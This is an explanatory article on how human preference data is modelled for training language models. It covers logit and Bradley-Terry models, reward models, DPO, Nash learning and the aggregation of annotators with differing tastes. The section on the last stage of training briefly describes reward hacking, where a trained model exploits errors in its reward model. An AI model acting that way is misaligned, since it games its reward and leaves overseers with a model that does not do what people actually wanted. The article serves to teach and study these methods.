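# Modelling human preferences for AI alignment with behavioural economics and psychometrics

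## Preferences, choices and human feedback: the basic models

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems train them partly on human judgements. People called annotators compare or rate a system's outputs, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to produce more of what they preferred. The algorithm needs a reward, meaning a number to maximise, so somebody has to decide how an annotator's choice between two answers relates to what the annotator wants. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have mostly borrowed from economics, psychology and survey research, which have studied how to infer wants from choices for about a century. Most systems trained on human comparisons use one formula from that literature, the logit model.

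### What a single pick contains

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

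That pick is one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caution or the extra length, or whether the choice was close. For a factual question, a developer could look up the answer instead of relying on preferences, but much of what people ask has no answer to look up. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better, a question that only somebody's preference can settle.

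Turning an annotator's pick into a number takes several assumptions, the most basic being that each answer has a utility, a number that represents how much the annotator values it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this: the annotator can rank any two answers (completeness), and the rankings never run in a circle, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). If these conditions hold, the pick shows that the chosen answer has the higher utility.

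An ordinal utility shows only the order of a person's preferences, not how strong they are, so the numbers 2 and 1 mean the same as 900 and 3. In a cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also have meaning, as they do on a thermometer. Economists first treated utility as cardinal. *The New Science of Pleasure* (McFadden, 2013) traces this idea from Jeremy Bentham's sums of pleasure and pain to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined a machine that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment. By the middle of the twentieth century, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson had reduced utility to an ordinal index, since the order of a consumer's preferences is enough to explain what they buy with a given budget.

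Annotators only rank answers, but training a language model on their feedback requires cardinal rewards, where the size of the gaps matters as well as the order. This is because the model produces different answers to the same question with different probabilities, and the training algorithm maximises the average reward over them. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A model that always gives the middle answer averages 1, and so does a model that gives the best and worst answers with equal probability. Raising the top reward to 100 keeps the order the same but raises the second model's average to 50.

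John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to recover a cardinal utility from choices between gambles, if those choices obey a few axioms. Lambert describes their theorem as the result developers rely on when they fit a single reward to human preferences, but thinks that essentially none of its conditions hold for annotators. Annotators also do not choose between gambles. In practice, developers estimate how far apart the options' utilities are by making an assumption about error in annotators' choices.

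A revealed preference is what an observer infers from someone's choices, while a stated preference is what people say they want or would choose. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Leon Thurstone ran what McFadden describes as the first stated-preference experiment on consumer demand. Leading economists dismissed it, partly because the choices were hypothetical. McFadden, however, finds that stated choices predict well when people pick from a few realistic, familiar and fully described products, ideally with some chance of receiving the one they pick. Predictions are worse when people rate items on a scale or judge unfamiliar ones.

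An annotator's choice between two answers resembles a stated preference in most respects, although it looks like a revealed one because it is a choice. It helps that annotators see both answers in full, but they usually have no use for the answer they pick. They also often work from pages of instructions about what "better" means, so their choices may reflect the instructions as much as their own preferences.

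### Where the logit model came from

Thurstone's law of comparative judgement (1927) accounts for error in choices by assuming that an option produces a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. These impressions follow a bell curve around a central value, and the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer the central values of two options are, the more often the person's choice between them will change. This is a random utility model, in which people choose the option whose utility plus a random term is highest. How often one option is chosen over another therefore gives information about the size of the difference in their utilities.

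The formula that AI developers use has different and more scattered origins, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces. Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and the version for two options is named after them. Each option i has a positive strength s(i), and A beats B with probability s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options and derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer (economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives). During the 1960s several researchers showed that Luce's rule is also a random utility model, with a particular distribution in place of Thurstone's bell curve.

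McFadden brought it into economics in a 1974 paper. In Access Magazine, he recalled drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to find a practical way to predict choices between discrete options, such as driving or taking the bus, from their costs and other attributes. He shared the 2000 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, partly for this work.

McFadden also changed the meaning of the random term. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains that for Thurstone and Luce an individual's choice is a matter of chance. In McFadden's version, people know exactly what they want, and the randomness represents what the analyst cannot observe about people and options. The algebra is identical, but the predictions for annotators differ. Under Thurstone and Luce's interpretation, an annotator who sees the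 same pair twice will sometimes switch answers, whereas under McFadden's the annotator repeats the first answer and the variation comes from differences between annotators. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using a dataset in which each annotator judges each pair once.

### The derivation

Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B, with utilities u(A) and u(B). At the moment of choice the annotator values them at u(A) + ε_A and u(B) + ε_B, where the two error terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a draw falls below some value x is

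exp(−e^(−βx)).

The positive number β sets how narrow the curve is. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.28/β, so a larger β means smaller errors.

Write d for the utility gap u(A) − u(B). The annotator picks A whenever ε_B is smaller than ε_A + d. Hold ε_A fixed at some value x. The chance that ε_B falls below x + d is then exp(−e^(−βd) · e^(−βx)). To allow for every possible x, average this chance over the Gumbel density of ε_A, which is βe^(−βx) · exp(−e^(−βx)):

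P(A over B) = ∫ βe^(−βx) · exp(−(1 + e^(−βd)) · e^(−βx)) dx.

Now substitute t = e^(−βx). The integral becomes that of exp(−(1 + e^(−βd)) · t) for t from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). So

P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. Setting each strength s(i) equal to e^(βu(i)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

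Researchers use the Gumbel curve mainly because it gives a simple formula. Thurstone's bell curve leads to the probit model, which has no such formula, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) also cites evidence that the exact distribution matters little in applications.

### The rationality parameter and the scale of utility

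Alignment researchers call β the rationality parameter. It measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher utility. If two answers differ in utility by 1, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an annotator with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. This probability approaches 50% as β falls towards zero and 100% as β grows without limit.

The model also ties comparisons to one another, so data can contradict it. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for each. Odds multiply under the logit model, so A must beat C with odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Real preferences can break this pattern altogether. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists cycles among the known violations. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because a different attribute decides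 each comparison.

Choice data cannot separate β from the scale of utility, however many choices are collected. The formula contains only the product of β and the utility gap, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For example, a gap of 1 with β = 2 and a gap of 2 with β = 1 both give an 88% probability of choosing the option with higher utility. Adding the same constant to every utility also leaves the predictions unchanged. In statistical terms, neither β nor the scale of utility is identifiable, meaning that even unlimited choice data could not determine either one. Developers usually set β to 1 and let the scale of the fitted scores absorb it.

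The same problem arises when comparing annotators. Liu and colleagues review methods that give each annotator a separate β but assume a shared reward function, so that careful annotators count for more. Suppose one annotator prefers the politer of two answers 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time. If both value politeness equally, the second is twice as reliable on the β scale. But the second may instead care twice as much about politeness and be no more careful than the first. Their choices fit both explanations, and only the assumption of a shared reward favours the first. Liu and colleagues object instead that one β per person is too rigid, since someone may judge some kinds of prompt reliably and others poorly.

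### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the logit model. The usual sequence follows InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Developers begin with a language model trained to predict text on a very large body of writing, then train it further on good answers written by people to produce the starting model.

Developers next collect comparisons. The starting model generates two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Some interfaces also let annotators rate how strongly they prefer it. Lambert describes an eight-point scale without a tie, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a five-point scale that allows one. He reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Developers thus discard the reported strength of preferences and rely on the logit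 model to infer it from how often annotators choose one answer over another.

The comparisons train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. It is typically a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score, r. For each pair the training algorithm computes a penalty,

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the reward model to make the total as small as possible. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point higher the cost drops to 0.31, and if it scores one point lower the cost rises to 1.31. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this is the binary logit familiar to economists, estimated by maximum likelihood. A transport economist fits a few coefficients for cost and travel time; the reward model has a neural network in their place.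 Annotators seldom judge the same pair many times, so the network has to estimate frequencies by pooling pairs that it treats as similar.

Only differences in r enter the penalty, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore does not affect the fit, even if the constant differs between prompts. People would not necessarily like an answer that scores 5 on one prompt more than an answer that scores 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as a utility.

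In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process finds answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm maximises

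average reward − τ × drift,

where drift is the average log-ratio between the probability that the new model gives to an answer and the probability p₀ that the starting model gave it (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and τ is the weight of the penalty. The best solution has an exact form. The new probability p of an answer is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/τ).

The logit curve appears again here. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and A scores one point higher, then with τ = 1 the trained model gives A and B in the ratio 73 to 27. Halving τ makes the ratio 88 to 12. The constants that comparisons cannot determine have no effect, because they shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. The scale of the scores does affect the trained model. When the logit model holds, the reward model learns β times utility, so annotators who make more errors produce flatter scores,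 and at the same τ the trained model moves less far from the starting model. Developers who tune τ by trial and error are therefore compensating for an unmeasured β, whether or not they realise it.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, turned the exact solution around: if p is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/τ), then r equals τ × log(p/p₀) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. The algorithm can therefore put τ × log(p/p₀) in place of r in the pairwise penalty, and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. As Zeng and colleagues show, this removes the reinforcement learning stage altogether. The logit model stays, since DPO is still a maximum-likelihood fit of Bradley–Terry choice probabilities.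 (Papers on DPO commonly write the penalty weight as β, which has nothing to do with how reliable an annotator is.)

### Stable preference plus random error

In their standard forms, RLHF and DPO both assume that feedback is a stable preference plus random error. They represent the preference as a single utility for each answer, which is the same for all annotators and stays constant throughout annotation. They also assume that the errors are independent and favour neither answer.

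If that account is right, an annotator who errs often still picks the better answer more than half the time, and the errors average out with enough comparisons. More comparisons do not correct errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, observes that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has 0.5 more utility than the wrong one, but the wrong one sounds more confident, and its tone affects the annotator's choice as much as an extra utility of 1 would. With β = 1, the annotator picks the wrong answer 62% of the time. A million further comparisons would estimate that 62% very precisely, and the reward model would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

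Preferences may also be unstable. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards, such as the score in a game, whereas preferences drift, possibly even while an annotator works through a long batch of examples that the model treats as independent. People may not even have a preference before they are asked. Some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who hold no view, and others are constructed preferences, which people form while answering.

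Survey researchers and psychologists judge measurements by two standards that help distinguish these problems. The first is reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. If an annotator sees the same two answers a week later and picks the other one, the measurement is unreliable for that pair.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. If annotators always picked the longer answer, they would agree perfectly with themselves and one another, but their choices would still be a poor measure of which answer was more helpful.

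The rationality parameter β measures only reliability, or how consistently an annotator chooses. On the psychologists' reading of the random term, an annotator who picks the better answer 73% of the time will repeat an earlier pick only 61% of the time, and one who picks it 88% of the time will repeat a pick 79% of the time. Annotators who consistently preferred longer answers would have a very high β, even if the longer answers were no better.

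## The logit model inside reward models

A reward model is a discrete-choice model like the ones McFadden used to forecast travel, so it makes the logit model's assumptions about how people choose. The odds between two answers must stay the same whatever other answers are available, preferences cannot be circular, and the chance of choosing the better answer must follow the logistic curve. Researchers have tried to relax each of these assumptions, mostly in experiments where AI systems replaced human annotators.

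### Near-duplicate answers

McFadden's example of the red and blue buses shows what can go wrong with the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red. Commuters don't care about the colour, so half of them should still drive and a quarter should take each colour of bus. But the logit model keeps the odds between driving and the blue bus at 1 to 1. Since the red bus is as good as the blue one, the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which means a third of the drivers would switch to the bus because of the repainting.

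The mistake comes from giving each option its own independent random term. Whatever makes a commuter favour the blue bus on a given morning, such as a lack of parking, makes them favour the red bus just as much. Economists handle this by allowing the random terms of similar options to be correlated, as in the nested logit model, where the analyst groups similar options in advance.

Language models constantly produce near-identical answers, like the red and blue buses, because almost any answer can be worded in many ways. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a case where 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and all are indifferent between answers of their preferred kind. If annotators compare one answer of each kind, the popular one wins 60% of the time and its reward comes out 0.41 higher. If they instead choose among two answers of the popular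 kind and one of the other, the two popular answers get 30% of the choices each and the unpopular one gets 40%. The logit model then gives the unpopular answer a reward 0.29 higher, and RLHF trains the language model to produce it.

A starting model that favours the popular kind makes this worse, because more answers of that kind compete for the same supporters. In mixed sets, which contain both kinds, the logit model scores a kind lower if annotators choose it less often than its share of the answers. Suppose the starting model produces the popular kind 80% of the time and annotators choose from sets of four. The popular kind then makes up 66% of the answers in mixed sets on average, so it needs more than 66% support to get the higher reward.

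Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to favour the informative answer 70% of the time and the concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of choices correctly. When each set instead held one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model's accuracy fell below 50% and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. As in the bus example, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

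Most developers collect pairs, so there is no third option to split the vote. In the simulations, both RLHF and DPO learned the popular kind from pairs. The assumption can still cause errors if developers change the training method. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a language model reflect the range of preferences in a population, treats the log-probability of an answer as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer one with 100. When trained on pairs, the model learns to make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. Because the other idea has ten times as many wordings, the trained model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Longer texts have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers. They prove that another method, sequence likelihood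 calibration, fails in the same way. RLHF and DPO avoid this problem because they scale the starting model's probabilities up or down, and splitting an idea into more wordings does not raise its total probability.

### Learning from larger sets

Xu and colleagues suggested that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs, but proposed no new algorithm. OpenAI had done this for InstructGPT by splitting each annotator's ranking of several answers into all its pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, instead train on the ranked choice itself, meaning the best answer or the best few from a set. They extend DPO with two models of how people make such choices.

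The logit version treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. This keeps the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A Mallows model instead assumes a central ranking of all the answers. Each step down that ranking within the set multiplies an answer's probability of being chosen by φ, a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 1/2, the best of three answers is chosen 57% of the time, the next 29% and the worst 14%. With the same φ, the better answer in any pair wins 67% of the time, however large the gap in utility.

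The Mallows model breaks the independence assumption, but it does not solve the bus problem because it contains no information about which options resemble each other. If driving ranks above both buses, adding the second bus lowers the share of drivers from 67% to 57%, although that share should not change.

Tang and Feng generated five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts and had a reward model rank them. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the rankings and compared it with a version trained by DPO on only the top and bottom answers. The scores below are the percentages of comparisons each version won against answers from older GPT-4 models on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Another AI model judged the comparisons.

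| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Logit, best two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows, best two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The large gain on AlpacaEval 2 nearly disappears after adjusting for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. The gain on Arena-Hard disappears with a different judge. Mistral-7B gave better results on AlpacaEval 2, where its length-adjusted score rose from 23.3 with DPO to 29.6 with the Mallows model, but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Splitting the rankings into pairs and running DPO on all of them took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the ranked-choice methods, and produced lower scores than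 ordinary DPO.

So ranked-choice training may improve models somewhat, but this experiment cannot show that it handles human choices better. The rankings came from a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that was fitted with the logit model. This reward model gives each answer a single score, so there were no groups of annotators whose votes could split between near-duplicate answers.

### Preferences that run in a circle

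Any reward model, logit or not, gives each answer one number, and numbers cannot form a cycle. Groups of people can. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B and C:

- Ana: A, then B, then C
- Ben: B, then C, then A
- Chloe: C, then A, then B

Ana and Chloe prefer answer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, yet every answer loses to another by two votes to one. No reward model can match all three majorities, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The best logit fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split in each pair.

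Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also show that with three or more annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their proof assumes that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random and that every possible ranking has some chance of being drawn. Real annotators probably agree much more than that on which answers are terrible. One cycle among thousands of answers may also do little harm, especially if the answers in the cycle are about equally good.

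Measured rates are lower, though they come from AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgements formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles can arise when a language model uses different orderings on different occasions, each consistent in itself, much as Ana, Ben and Chloe each have their own ordering.

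Developers can also keep the logit model and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* looks for preference cycles and corrects or down-weights the comparisons that cause them. This makes sense when the cycles come from near ties or careless answers. But the paper also lists conflicts between groups of annotators as a cause, and correcting those comparisons overrules some people's real preferences.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give up the single score. They train a preference model, which takes two answers at once and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Nothing forces these predictions into a ranking, so the model can represent cycles. But without a score to maximise, the developers need another way to define the best language model. Munos and colleagues imagine a game in which two language models answer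 the same prompt and the one whose answer people prefer wins. They look for the model p that does best against its strongest opponent p′:

maximise over p the minimum over p′ of P(p over p′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. In the example, a model that always answers A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with a model that always answers C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. In practice, the usual drift penalty also applies to both players.

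The equilibrium also responds more smoothly to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If one group grows slightly, a model that maximises reward can switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, whereas the equilibrium probabilities shift by about as much as the group sizes. Adding an option can cause a similar jump. In a test on synthetic preferences, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that RLHF almost always produced option B when the only alternative was R, but almost always produced R once a third option was added. The maximal lottery, voting theory's name for this kind of equilibrium, produced B in both cases.

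Dropping the single score does not by itself protect minorities. Liu, Long and colleagues show that without a drift penalty, if one answer beats every other by even a slim majority, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. The model mixes answers only when no such winner exists.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. During training, the model competed against a blend of itself and the starting model, and its reward was the predicted probability of winning. The best version beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. Against the same RLHF model, a version trained only against itself won 49%, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. The researchers say they meant the test to show that the method works in practice, not that it is better than RLHF, because the two approaches rely on different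 learned models and the team did little tuning. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) later applied the same game to diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. But in October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described the logit model as heavily used in RLHF.

### The shape of the curve

Even if preferences have no cycles and annotators see only pairs, the logit model can misjudge how far apart two answers are, because it uses one particular curve to convert win rates into utility gaps. Thurstone's normally distributed errors would give nearly the same curve, but other kinds of error would not. Suppose that appearing first adds 1.5 to an answer's utility, that the interface shows the answers in random order, and that β = 4. An answer whose utility is 1 higher then wins only 56% of the time, because whichever answer appears first usually wins, while an answer whose utility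 is 2 higher wins 94% of the time. Fitted to these win rates, the logit model would make the second gap more than eleven times as large as the first, when it is only twice as large. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but RLHF also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, estimates the language model without assuming a curve, an approach that econometricians have used for choice data since the 1970s and 1980s. He builds on the fact that DPO expresses rewards through the language model's own probabilities. For answers A and B, let

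t = log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)).

DPO assumes that annotators choose A with probability σ(τt). Kallus assumes only that this probability is Ψ(t), where Ψ is some unknown curve that never falls as t increases.

He offers three ways to train the model:

- **Profiling** fits the rising curve that best matches the choices at the current values of t, adjusts the language model with that curve held fixed, and repeats.
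- **Orthogonalising** estimates the curve by averaging choices over pairs with similar t. Its advantage is that small errors in the curve have a much smaller effect on the trained model, roughly in proportion to their square.
- **Ranking** skips the curve. It trains the language model to give a higher t to pairs where annotators chose A than to pairs where they chose B.

Like utility in the logit model, t has no identifiable scale. Kallus handles this by limiting how far the trained model may drift from the starting model and rescaling t to meet that limit. Comparisons among three or more answers can determine the relative sizes of the gaps between them, because t for A against C must equal t for A against B plus t for B against C, and a nonlinear rescaling of t would break that equality.

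Kallus proves that, with enough data, each method approaches the model with the highest average reward within the drift limit, whatever the true curve. For simple classes of model, the error of the orthogonalised and ranking versions shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. He proves no rate for profiling. The guarantees hold only if each answer has a single reward, so they do not cover cyclic preferences. The same curve must also apply to every pair, and the algorithm must find the exact optimum, which training a neural network does not ensure.

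In his simulations, Kallus generated choices from curves like the one in the answer-order example. All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As it moved away from logistic, DPO got worse and the orthogonalised method did best. He then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated choices for 5,000 prompts. DPO again did worse when the true curve was not logistic, but the profiling and orthogonalised methods were unstable. The ranking version was the most stable, although in practice it uses a logistic approximation that the proof does not cover. These results show that the methods help when the true curve is not logistic, but they do not show whether human annotators' choices follow a logistic curve.

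Tang and Feng's results on pairs are relevant to the same question. Their Mallows model replaces the logistic curve with a step, so the better answer wins equally often whether the gap between the two answers is large or small. It beat DPO on Arena-Hard with both judges. However, their method also gives more weight to prompts where it estimates preferences to be more consistent, so the change of curve may not explain the gain.

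*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that corrects for possible errors in the preference model. The method first uses the preference model to predict how often the new language model's answers would beat the starting model's. It then adjusts that prediction using the gap between the annotators' actual choices and the predicted ones, with more weight on answers that the new model gives more often than the starting model did. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the preference model is right or the developers know how probable each answer was under the model that produced it. Developers know those probabilities when their own starting model wrote the answers, but often not when they use a public dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues report better results than existing methods, but they cap the weights to keep training stable,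 which can reintroduce some of the preference model's error.

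## Averaging people who want different things

A reward model fitted to annotators' choices can be wrong about what they want on average, even if every annotator follows the logit model exactly. When annotators have different tastes, the standard fit treats their disagreements as random error and learns the reward of an imaginary person whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

### Mixed logit

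Economists have had a model for such populations since 1980. In mixed logit, each person has their own tastes θ, a list of numbers for how much they value each attribute of an option. Given θ, the person chooses by the ordinary logit formula. The share of the population that picks option i is the average of those logit probabilities over the distribution G of tastes:

P(i) = ∫ P(i given θ) dG(θ).

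Train (2009), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives the example of anglers choosing where to fish. Some like a campground at the site because they can stay overnight, and others dislike the crowds and noise. The estimated taste for campgrounds follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them. An analyst who used a single coefficient near that mean would conclude that anglers hardly care about campgrounds, even though more than half of them have a coefficient above 1 or below −1.

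Mixed logit also handles the red bus and blue bus problem, because the population can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives even though each commuter obeys it. If half the commuters strongly prefer driving and half strongly prefer the bus, a new red bus takes nearly all its passengers from the blue one. McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their theorem doesn't determine which distribution of tastes to use, though, and the data may not identify it.

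Repeated choices by the same person help separate taste from random error, because an angler who dislikes campgrounds will keep avoiding them, whereas errors vary between choices. Datasets for training AI often lack such repeated choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that annotators are often anonymous or judge too few pairs for their individual preferences to be estimated.

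### When most choices favour the worse option

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should include a certain kind of content. Compared with leaving it out, 70% of people value it at +1 and 30% at −4. The average utility is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5,

so people would on average be better off without it. With β = 1, the first group picks the version with the content 73% of the time and the second group 1.8% of the time. Over the whole population the content wins

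0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517,

or about 52% of comparisons. The reward model gives it a reward of about +0.07, and RLHF trains the chatbot to include it.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a general version of this example to show how badly the standard fit can do. If the minority's utility were −100 instead of −4, the average would fall to −29.3, but the content would still win 51% of comparisons because the minority already rejects it almost every time. A population of nearly indifferent people who all valued the content at +0.07 would also choose it 52% of the time.

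### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the standard reward fitted to a mixed population ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Actual training only approximates this ranking, since developers don't sample all pairs equally and a neural network has to generalise between them.

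To see how this differs from majority rule, suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes errors. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest even though most annotators prefer A. If C were not in the data, A would score highest.

B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A's supporters have a reason to lie. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 40% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model generally have this incentive.

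An answer's Borda count can also be computed by finding its percentile in each person's ranking of all the answers, then averaging over people. The strength of a person's preference matters only to the extent that it changes that percentile. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from richer families. Those customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few students who depend on it.

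The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and equally spread for every answer. The Pell Grant breaks the equal-spread condition because it divides the customers far more than most other content would. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

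### How much average utility a method can lose

That proof assumes annotators always pick the answer they prefer. Under the logit model they make errors, and how often they do so gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this information helps. In their model, each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, measured in the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the best possible average utility in every population.

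When each person supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. This comes to 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The proof uses β = 5, a long list of answers, and a population whose comparisons cannot reveal which answer is best. About 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the rest at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the rest at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any ordinary one, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, which averages out at one half. Everybody is indifferent between the ordinary answers, so those comparisons also split evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but a training method cannot identify it from these data and, with a long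 list, will almost certainly choose a different answer.

More reliable annotators (larger β) make things worse because the logistic curve flattens earlier. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight over the range of possible utilities, so averaging choice frequencies is much like averaging utilities. At β = 10, someone with a utility gap of 0.5 already picks the better answer 99% of the time, so someone with a gap of 1 can hardly pick it more often.

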